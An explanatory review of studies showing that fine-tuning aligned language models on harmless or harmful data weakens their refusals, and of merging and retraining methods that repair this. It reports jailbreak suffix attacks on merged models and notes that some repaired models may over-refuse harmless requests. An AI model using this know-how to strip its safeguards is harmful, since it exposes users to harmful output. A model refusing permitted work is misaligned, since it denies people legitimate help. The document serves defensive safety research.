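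Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first reported that harmless data can weaken refusals. They tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat with one pass through the data. Training on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's share from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar collection, raised the shares to 23.9% and 12.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and much smaller batches than the recommended settings in Qi and colleagues' main tests, which may help explain why the effect Guo and colleagues found was larger.

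In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment many times to see how stable the result is. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, using versions from Qi and colleagues that leave out safety-related questions. They trained LoRA corrections for five epochs and saved the model after each one. They did each run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

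The models were tested on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 topics, including insults, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. An automatic judge decided whether each reply gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of replies that did. The score rose substantially in every combination of model and data. Training for more epochs either raised it further or left it at the higher level.

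Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names and download links in their paper belong to the base versions, while the aligned versions have "Instruct" in their names. If they did use the base versions, the models had little refusal training to lose, and much of the rise may come from learning to answer requests of any kind. This problem doesn't affect the results of Qi and colleagues, since both of their models were aligned.

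The same doubt affects an otherwise clever control, in which Fraser and colleagues had the original Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less, and with the Dolly questions it even fell after the first epoch. They conclude that the new content causes the damage, not the mechanics of LoRA and 4-bit storage. That is reasonable for an aligned model. But a base model's own answers would also teach it little about how to answer, so the control would give the same result if the models had never learned to refuse.

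A smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, had the opposite result. The model answered fewer harmful requests after tuning on the same data. OpenAI's training log lists a check against its usage policies, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company adds other protections too. But the harmful answers that the tuned model still gave could be worse, including threats and sexual insults that the original had not written.

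### The same training, different scores

Two runs that differed only in their random seed could give quite different results. In the most extreme case, Llama tuned on Dolly for four epochs had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. If a researcher tested a new defence once and saw the score fall from 0.82 to 0.73, the change of seed alone might explain the drop.

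Part of this variation comes from how a model picks each token. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable one, but at 0.7 it sometimes picks others, so the same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test five times on one model at 0.7, the scores generally varied more after tuning than before. The higher temperature also raised the average harmfulness of the tuned Llama models, though the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped. It made no visible difference to Mistral.

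The score is also a poor measure of how bad an answer is. The researchers used a content-moderation tool to rate the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Tuning on Dolly raised both the average and the highest toxicity of Mistral's answers. Llama fulfilled more of these requests after tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less, and some were harmless nonsense.

Larger, clearly aligned models also vary from one fine-tuning run to the next. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights for *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds typically differed by 5 percentage points in the share of harmful requests answered, and in one case by 26.

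A researcher comparing two fine-tuning methods needs several training runs of each. A developer has a simpler task, because they will deploy only one of the resulting models. They should test that exact model repeatedly, at the sampling temperature its users will get.

### Which harmless data does the damage

Alpaca and Dolly cover many kinds of requests, so they poorly represent the data used to fine-tune a model for one job. Cao and colleagues compared three general data sets, including one with programming requests, with two narrow ones, GSM8K (arithmetic problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered, as a range across the data sets of each kind and three seeds.

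| Model | Original | After general instructions | After arithmetic or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

Fine-tuning on the narrow data barely changed refusals in these five models. This helps the economic case, since extracting cyst sizes from a report looks more like answering a medical exam question than responding to an open request for help. The data used to tune a model to write customer emails would be closer to the general kind.

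But the rule rests on only two narrow data sets, and it already has exceptions. Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems raised the rate by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on the same problems weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-chat.

How much weaker refusals matter also depends on who can write to the model. If a hospital's software sends it only radiology reports and accepts only a fixed list of fields in return, a harmful request is unlikely to reach it. Weaker refusals would matter more if the same model were behind a public chat window, where anyone could send it a harmful request.

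### The model recognises harm but answers anyway

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the weaker refusals. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other skills missing from the fine-tuning data, or fine-tuning may strengthen a tendency to comply that competes with refusing. Every example in Alpaca pairs a request with a helpful answer, so fine-tuning can lower the model's error by making it more likely to start an answer, whatever the request.

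Cao and colleagues tested one version of the forgetting explanation, that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values that is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They then applied the probe unchanged to the tuned versions. They took the values from two points, the last token of the request and the last formatting token after it, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

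They measured how well the probe separates the two kinds of request by

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless ones) / spread of the scores

Suppose the averages in the original model are 10 and 0 and the spread is 1, so d′ is 10. If tuning shrinks the gap between them to 5.3 and widens the spread to 1.3, d′ falls to 4.1, or 41% of the original. Just before the answer, d′ was typically a similar 38% of the original in models that had lost refusals, compared with 87% in models that had kept them.

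At the end of the request, by contrast, all 138 models kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including a Ministral model that answered 92% of harmful requests. So the tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this distinction had less effect on how they began their answers. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that take spoken requests.

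The probe was less accurate on requests from collections it was not trained on, even in the original models. On those requests, the weakened models kept about 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so some of the distinction may fade. Cao and colleagues also do not claim that the shift before the answer causes the lost refusals, and the two could merely occur together.

Guo and colleagues tried to show a cause by copying the internal values after the last layer of an aligned Llama, just before it produced its first token, into the same place in the tuned version. This restored 97% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. However, the model does little after the last layer except turn these values into token probabilities, so copying them would restore most of that preference wherever the damage was.

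Guo and colleagues' repair experiments are more informative. When they forced one tuned Llama to begin its answers with "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% without any change to the weights. Training on just ten refused requests brought the rate to zero in models tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 refused requests were enough for models tuned on 5,000. This suggests the models still had some sense of which requests are harmful, since relearning that from nothing would probably take more examples. But training on ten refusals could also make a model refuse too readily, and the exam scores reported for the repaired models don't measure that.

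Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed refusals into the Alpaca data. Adding between 250 and 1,000 refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers only from 31.8% to about 20–22%. The order of training may matter. Guo and colleagues trained on the refusals last, so the other data could not weaken their effect. Developers can also merge the tuned model with the safer original.

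Fine-tuning should increase a model's tendency to comply most when the training data contain requests that the model used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training a model to answer harmless requests it had wrongly refused can also make it more likely to answer harmful ones. This complicates fixing over-refusal, because the obvious fix is to train on such requests. That fix can still work, but the developer has to measure refusals of harmful requests again afterwards.

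### Harmful data do something worse

When fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, the models complied more often with harmful requests. Training on harmful data can make a model misbehave even when the question is innocent. Gulati and Raval (2026, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*) tuned Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. Another model rated how misaligned the answers were, from 0 to 100. Counting only the worst of three answers to each question, the average rose from 1.4 to 70.7.

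The score was still 39.1 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. (The paper gives the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, so one of the two may be a copying error.) Further training on harmless answers reduced the misbehaviour but did not remove it, whereas ten examples were enough to restore refusals after harmless tuning. A company that tunes a model on its customers' messages therefore has good reason to screen them, even if it expects few bad ones.

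### Distilling Qwen2.5-7B into a ready-made 3B model

A developer who wants a small model with broader uses can distil a larger one into it. Developers also use distillation to repair pruned models, but here the student is intact and already aligned. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to match the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca. They tested both models and the student on the same four measures of trustworthiness that they had used for pruning and quantization:

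| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher | 83.78 | 41.53 | 67.05 | 28.33 | 55.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 80.13 | 40.48 | 68.79 | 29.99 | 54.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, distilled | 82.12 | 41.36 | 69.88 | 32.45 | 56.45 |

The student improved on all four measures and overtook its teacher. Lin and colleagues credit the guidance of a more trustworthy model, which could explain the gains in ethics and privacy. It can't easily explain the gains in robustness and fairness, because the teacher was weaker on both than the student was before training. Training on Alpaca might have produced those gains without any teacher, but the comparison doesn't include a 3B model trained that way.

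The overall gain of 1.6 points is also small for these tests. Storing the original 3B model in 4 bits with GPTQ, without further training, raised the same score by 1.15 points to 56.00. The distillation result comes from one pair of models and one data set, so it is weak evidence that distillation does not harm these four qualities.

None of the four measures covers refusals, and the distilled Qwen may well have lost some. In Cao and colleagues' main experiment, tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all seven chat models. A teacher that still refuses might limit the damage, but its probabilities on Alpaca's text train the student only to continue helpful answers.

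## Merging a fine-tuned model back with the safer model it came from

A developer whose fine-tuned model has started answering harmful requests usually still has the aligned model it came from. Averaging the two models' weights can restore many of the lost refusals without further training, because fine-tuning on harmless data mostly preserves the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from others. The merged model costs no more to run, but it may lose some of the skill gained from fine-tuning.

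### One mixing weight for the whole model

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tuned three aligned models on four tasks and merged each result with its starting model:

θ(merged) = (1 − λ) × θ(original) + λ × θ(tuned)

This is the same as adding λ times the task vector to the original. With LoRA, the developer only has to multiply the correction BA by λ. Farn and colleagues tried nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the best task score on held-out data.

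The cells below give the original, tuned and merged models in that order. A classifier judged the answers to 330 harmful requests.

| Task | Llama-3-8B: task score | Llama-3-8B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: task score | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 → 67.8 → 69.2 | 1.2% → 12.4% → 6.4% | 24.2 → 65.9 → 67.0 | 9.1% → 17.9% → 12.3% |
| Medical advice | 52.4 → 57.1 → 57.4 | 1.2% → 38.9% → 4.1% | 52.7 → 57.5 → 57.2 | 9.1% → 12.4% → 11.1% |
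| Programming | 71.6 → 74.2 → 75.3 | 1.2% → 11.7% → 4.3% | 85.9 → 88.1 → 89.4 | 9.1% → 8.0% → 7.9% |
| Tool use | 89.8 → 89.9 → 92.7 | 1.2% → 3.5% → 2.4% | 93.6 → 93.7 → 94.9 | 9.1% → 8.1% → 9.4% |

Merging made Llama safer on every task and slightly raised its task scores. Qwen had lost fewer refusals in fine-tuning and gained less from the merge. On tool use, Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose a little, back to about the original model's level. The medical and tool-use scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so the small gains in these scores don't show that the medical advice improved.

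Fine-tuning had also made Llama worse at following instructions, especially when it was tuned on the reasoning and medical data. Merging brought its IFEval score back close to the original model's.

Choosing λ by task score alone is risky. On the medical task, Llama merged using DARE scored 57.6 but still answered 23% of the harmful requests. DARE leaves the average weight change the same, so the λ chosen for it through validation was probably larger. Developers should also consider refusals when choosing λ, as Hammoud and colleagues did when merging specialist models.

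### How SafeMERGE decides which layers to merge

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) merge only the LoRA layers that fail a safety test. A layer here means one corrected matrix. They trained corrections for two attention matrices in each of Llama's 32 blocks, for a total of 64 layers.

For each layer, the method first computes what alignment training changed:

V = W(aligned) − W(base)

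It then multiplies the tuned model's LoRA update ΔW by a matrix built from V and measures how far this turns the update:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW

Multiplying by C turns an update towards the directions in which alignment training changed the layer. A low ρ means most of the update lies outside those directions. If ρ is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, the method merges the layer.

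Suppose V is the single column (3, 4). An update of (0, 1) becomes (2.4, 3.2), which gives a cosine of 0.8, so the layer stays as it is. An update of (1, 0) becomes (1.8, 2.4), with a cosine of 0.6, so the method replaces it with

ΔW(merged) = α × ΔW(tuned) + (1 − α) × ΔW(safe)

ΔW(safe) comes from a second LoRA run, which trains the aligned model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 and α = 0.8 for Llama 3.1 tuned on GSM8K, and the method merged 29 of the 64 layers.

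The test can pass an update that undoes alignment training. Djuhera and colleagues describe the layers it flags as orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but reversing an update doesn't change ρ. In the example, an update of (−3, −4) would undo alignment training exactly, yet its cosine is 1. V also contains everything else that alignment training changed, such as instruction-following. Because of these two problems, the case for using the test depends on its results.

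### SafeMERGE against four other repairs

Djuhera and colleagues compared it with four alternatives. SafeInstruct adds up to 2,500 safety examples to the tuning data. RESTA trains a LoRA model to be harmful and subtracts its changes from the tuned model. SafeLoRA uses the same cosine test but replaces a failing update with its projection CΔW. The fourth is their version of Farn and colleagues' merge with the aligned model.

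PubMedQA consists of questions about medical research. "Harmful" is the share of answers to the DirectHarm collection that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: PubMedQA | Harmful | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 73.8 | 11.3% | 74.4 | 11.3% | 54.6 | 14.2% |
| Tuned | 78.2 | 28.3% | 78.8 | 23.5% | 77.0 | 22.1% |
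| SafeInstruct | 77.4 | 12.5% | 78.5 | 11.8% | 77.8 | 12.5% |
| RESTA | 74.2 | 11.9% | 75.7 | 10.3% | 56.3 | 18.3% |
| Merge with the original | 77.1 | 13.5% | 77.4 | 14.2% | 65.7 | 17.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 77.9 | 15.1% | 78.3 | 16.7% | 78.1 | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8% | 79.0 | 9.1% | 78.4 | 10.1% |

Models merged with SafeMERGE kept all of the new skill and gave fewer harmful answers than even the original models. RESTA removed most of the skill gained from fine-tuning. SafeLoRA preserved the skill in this comparison but restored less of the lost safety. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, a 2026 paper, SafeLoRA had a harmful score of 18.0 and a task accuracy of 63.3%, both worse than the 8.4 and 77.5% of the paper's own merging method.

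SafeMERGE's lead comes partly from its safe reference. For Llama 3.1, the best reference gave harmful answers to only 6.3% of the requests, so SafeMERGE blends in a safer model than the plain merge does, which has to use the original. The plain merge may also reproduce Farn and colleagues' method poorly, because the printed formula adds half of the aligned model to the whole tuned model, making the coefficients add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

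Djuhera and colleagues chose the settings on the test data, as earlier work had done. When they repeated the search for Llama using only a fifth of the data, they got a similar threshold, and the results still held on the other four fifths.

### Why merging fewer layers can keep more skill

If tuning improved arithmetic mainly through one layer and weakened refusals mainly through another, merging both layers with those of the safer model at α = 0.8 would shrink both updates by a fifth, but merging only the second would leave the arithmetic update intact. In Llama 3.1, a full merge would keep 80% of the tuned update in each of the 64 layers, while merging only 29 layers keeps an average of 91% across all 64.

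The advantage disappears if the same layers are responsible for both the skill and the damage, or if the test selects the wrong layers. When Djuhera and colleagues raised the threshold and merged more layers, the model gave fewer harmful answers but scored lower on the task. Merging as few as eight layers removed much of the harm.

They also tried choosing layers by the size of the deviation instead of its direction. Llama's GSM8K score then fell to 42.1, far below the untuned model's 73.8. Blending in a small share of a safety-trained model shouldn't do that much damage by itself, so this result isn't strong evidence for the cosine test until the drop is explained.

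### Removing the suspect layers

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) deletes the ten most suspect LoRA corrections, which restores those matrices to their values in the original aligned model. In Farn and colleagues' formula, this means setting λ to 0 for those ten matrices and to 1 for the rest.

Their method also projects each update onto the directions changed by alignment training, then measures the distance d between the update and its projection. The score has the form

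score = constant × (d − average d)

The constant and the average are the same for every layer, so only distance determines the ranking. A large update can get a high score because of its size, even if its direction is harmless.

The method still worked well in their tests. After Llama-2-7B-chat was tuned on Alpaca, 25.2% of its answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. SafeLoRA reduced this to 7.4% and Safe Pruning LoRA to 4.6%. Neither made the model's ordinary answers match the references less closely. But the table also gives a harmfulness score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least one figure is wrong.

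Most of their other tests mixed 100 harmful examples into the tuning data. The unsafe rate fell from 23.5% to 8.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 70.5% to 25.6% in Gemma-7B. Removing ten layers worked better than removing five or twenty.

Ao and colleagues also report about 12.5% less inference time, but they compare the pruned model with the original, which had no LoRA corrections to remove. Shorter answers after tuning might explain the difference. A developer who adds the corrections to the weights before serving the model gains no speed by deleting some of them.

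### What each method needs

| Method | Other models needed | Extra data | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with the original | Aligned original | None | None |
| SafeLoRA, Safe Pruning LoRA | Aligned original and its base model | None | None |
| SafeMERGE | Aligned original, its base model and a safe reference | 100–2,500 safety examples | One short run, reusable |
| RESTA | A harmful version of the model | Harmful requests with harmful answers | One short run, reusable |
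| SafeInstruct | None | 100–2,500 safety examples | A longer run for every tuned model |

All of the repairs also need test data to choose their settings. A base model isn't always available, since some developers release only the aligned version. *SafeGene* (2026) adds that merging often requires models with compatible structures, which can be a problem if their LoRA corrections cover different matrices.

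### Newer models, jailbreaks and over-refusal

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested several repairs on a Llama-3.2-3B model they had fine-tuned on 8,000 medical consultations.

| Version | HarmBench requests refused | MedMCQA | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 87.0% | 52.5 | – |
| Tuned | 57.5% | 50.6 | – |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 50.0 | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 46.5 | 16.6 seconds |
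| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 53.1 | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMERGE again preserved the medical skill but recovered only about half of the lost refusals. Its best threshold was 0.95, well above the 0.6 to 0.8 that Djuhera and colleagues recommend, so a developer can't rely on published settings. The strength of the repair matters even more. Task arithmetic here adds a task vector from safety training, scaled by 0.2. Adding the vector at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7, below what guessing would score.

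In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well merged models resist jailbreaks, which none of the results above show. They added a maths task vector to aligned models at several strengths, the same calculation as Farn and colleagues' merge, then attacked the merged models with a program that searches for an adversarial suffix. With λ = 0.6, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 10% of 50 plain requests and 28% of the attacked ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose only from 6% to 12%. When the researchers tried six public jailbreak templates on each request, at least one worked for 66–76% of requests on the Qwen merges and 22–24% on the Llama merges.

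The original Qwen already had this weakness. The suffix attack succeeded against it 48% of the time, so a merge that perfectly restored the original's behaviour would still be easy to attack.

Ma and colleagues also ran a version of SafeMERGE, but theirs removes layers whose updates lie inside the safety directions, while the published method merges layers whose updates lie outside them. Their own repair also removes the part of an update that overlaps with directions linked to refusal. It cut harmful answers from 46% to 18% in a model merged with one whose refusals had been deliberately removed. In a model tuned on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset, the rate barely changed (28% before the repair, 29% after), because only about 3% of the tuning update lay in those directions. Repairs that target refusal directions may therefore miss the damage caused by tuning on harmless data.

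The largest remaining gap in the evidence is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Farn, Djuhera and Ao and their colleagues did not test for it. Seth and colleagues included a separate test for it in their software but reported no results for individual repairs. Some of their repaired models refuse suspiciously often. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of harmful requests on average across seven tests, and a version tuned on maths and repaired with task arithmetic refused 97%. That could be a real improvement, or the model might now refuse many harmless requests too.

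### When repair costs less than prevention

Merging a model that has already been tuned is almost always cheaper than tuning it again with safety examples. For a new model, the cheaper option depends on how many tuned versions the developer plans to make, since SafeMERGE can use the same safe reference for all of them.

Djuhera and colleagues' settings allow a rough comparison of how much training each method needs. Tuning on GSM8K took six passes through the data, so adding 2,500 safety examples meant processing 15,000 more examples. The best safe reference for Llama 3.1 took ten passes over 1,000 examples, or 10,000 in total, which is fewer even for a single GSM8K model. Tuning on PubMedQA took only two passes, so safety data added 5,000 examples per run, and the two methods are equal at two tuned models. The total rises to 41,000 examples if we include the references of other sizes that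 they trained and rejected. SafeMERGE then needs less training from the third GSM8K model or the ninth PubMedQA model.

Fewer safety examples may also be enough, which would make prevention cheaper. Adding 100 safety examples to Llama 3.1's GSM8K data reduced harmful answers from 28.3% to 17.8%, more than half the way back to the original model's 11.3%. But small amounts aren't reliable. Llama-2 gave harmful answers 26.0% of the time with 100 safety examples in its PubMedQA data, compared with 12.5% without them.

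A little training after tuning may take even less compute. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained tuned models on a single example of a refused request, repeated ten times. For Llama-2-7B-chat tuned to write database queries, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 15.4% to zero in 0.02 GPU-hours, or about 72 seconds, without lowering the task score. Lisa, a method that uses safety data during tuning, took ten times as long and left the rate at 12.0%. The 72 seconds may not include choosing the example from 256 candidates, though a developer can reuse the published one. The paper's main comparison doesn't cover how often models refuse harmless requests.

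At these prices, testing the repaired model will often cost more than repairing it. Some repairs also add a cost to every request. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the tuned weights unchanged and runs a small network beside the model to send harmful prompts to a refusal. It reduced harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%, but the extra network has to check every prompt.

When fine-tuning severely damages a model's safety, a slower method can be justified. After tuning on legal data, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 52% of harmful requests in Seth and colleagues' tests. A task-arithmetic repair raised the refusal rate to 73% within seconds. Repeating the tuning with a safety constraint took hours but raised the rate to 94%.
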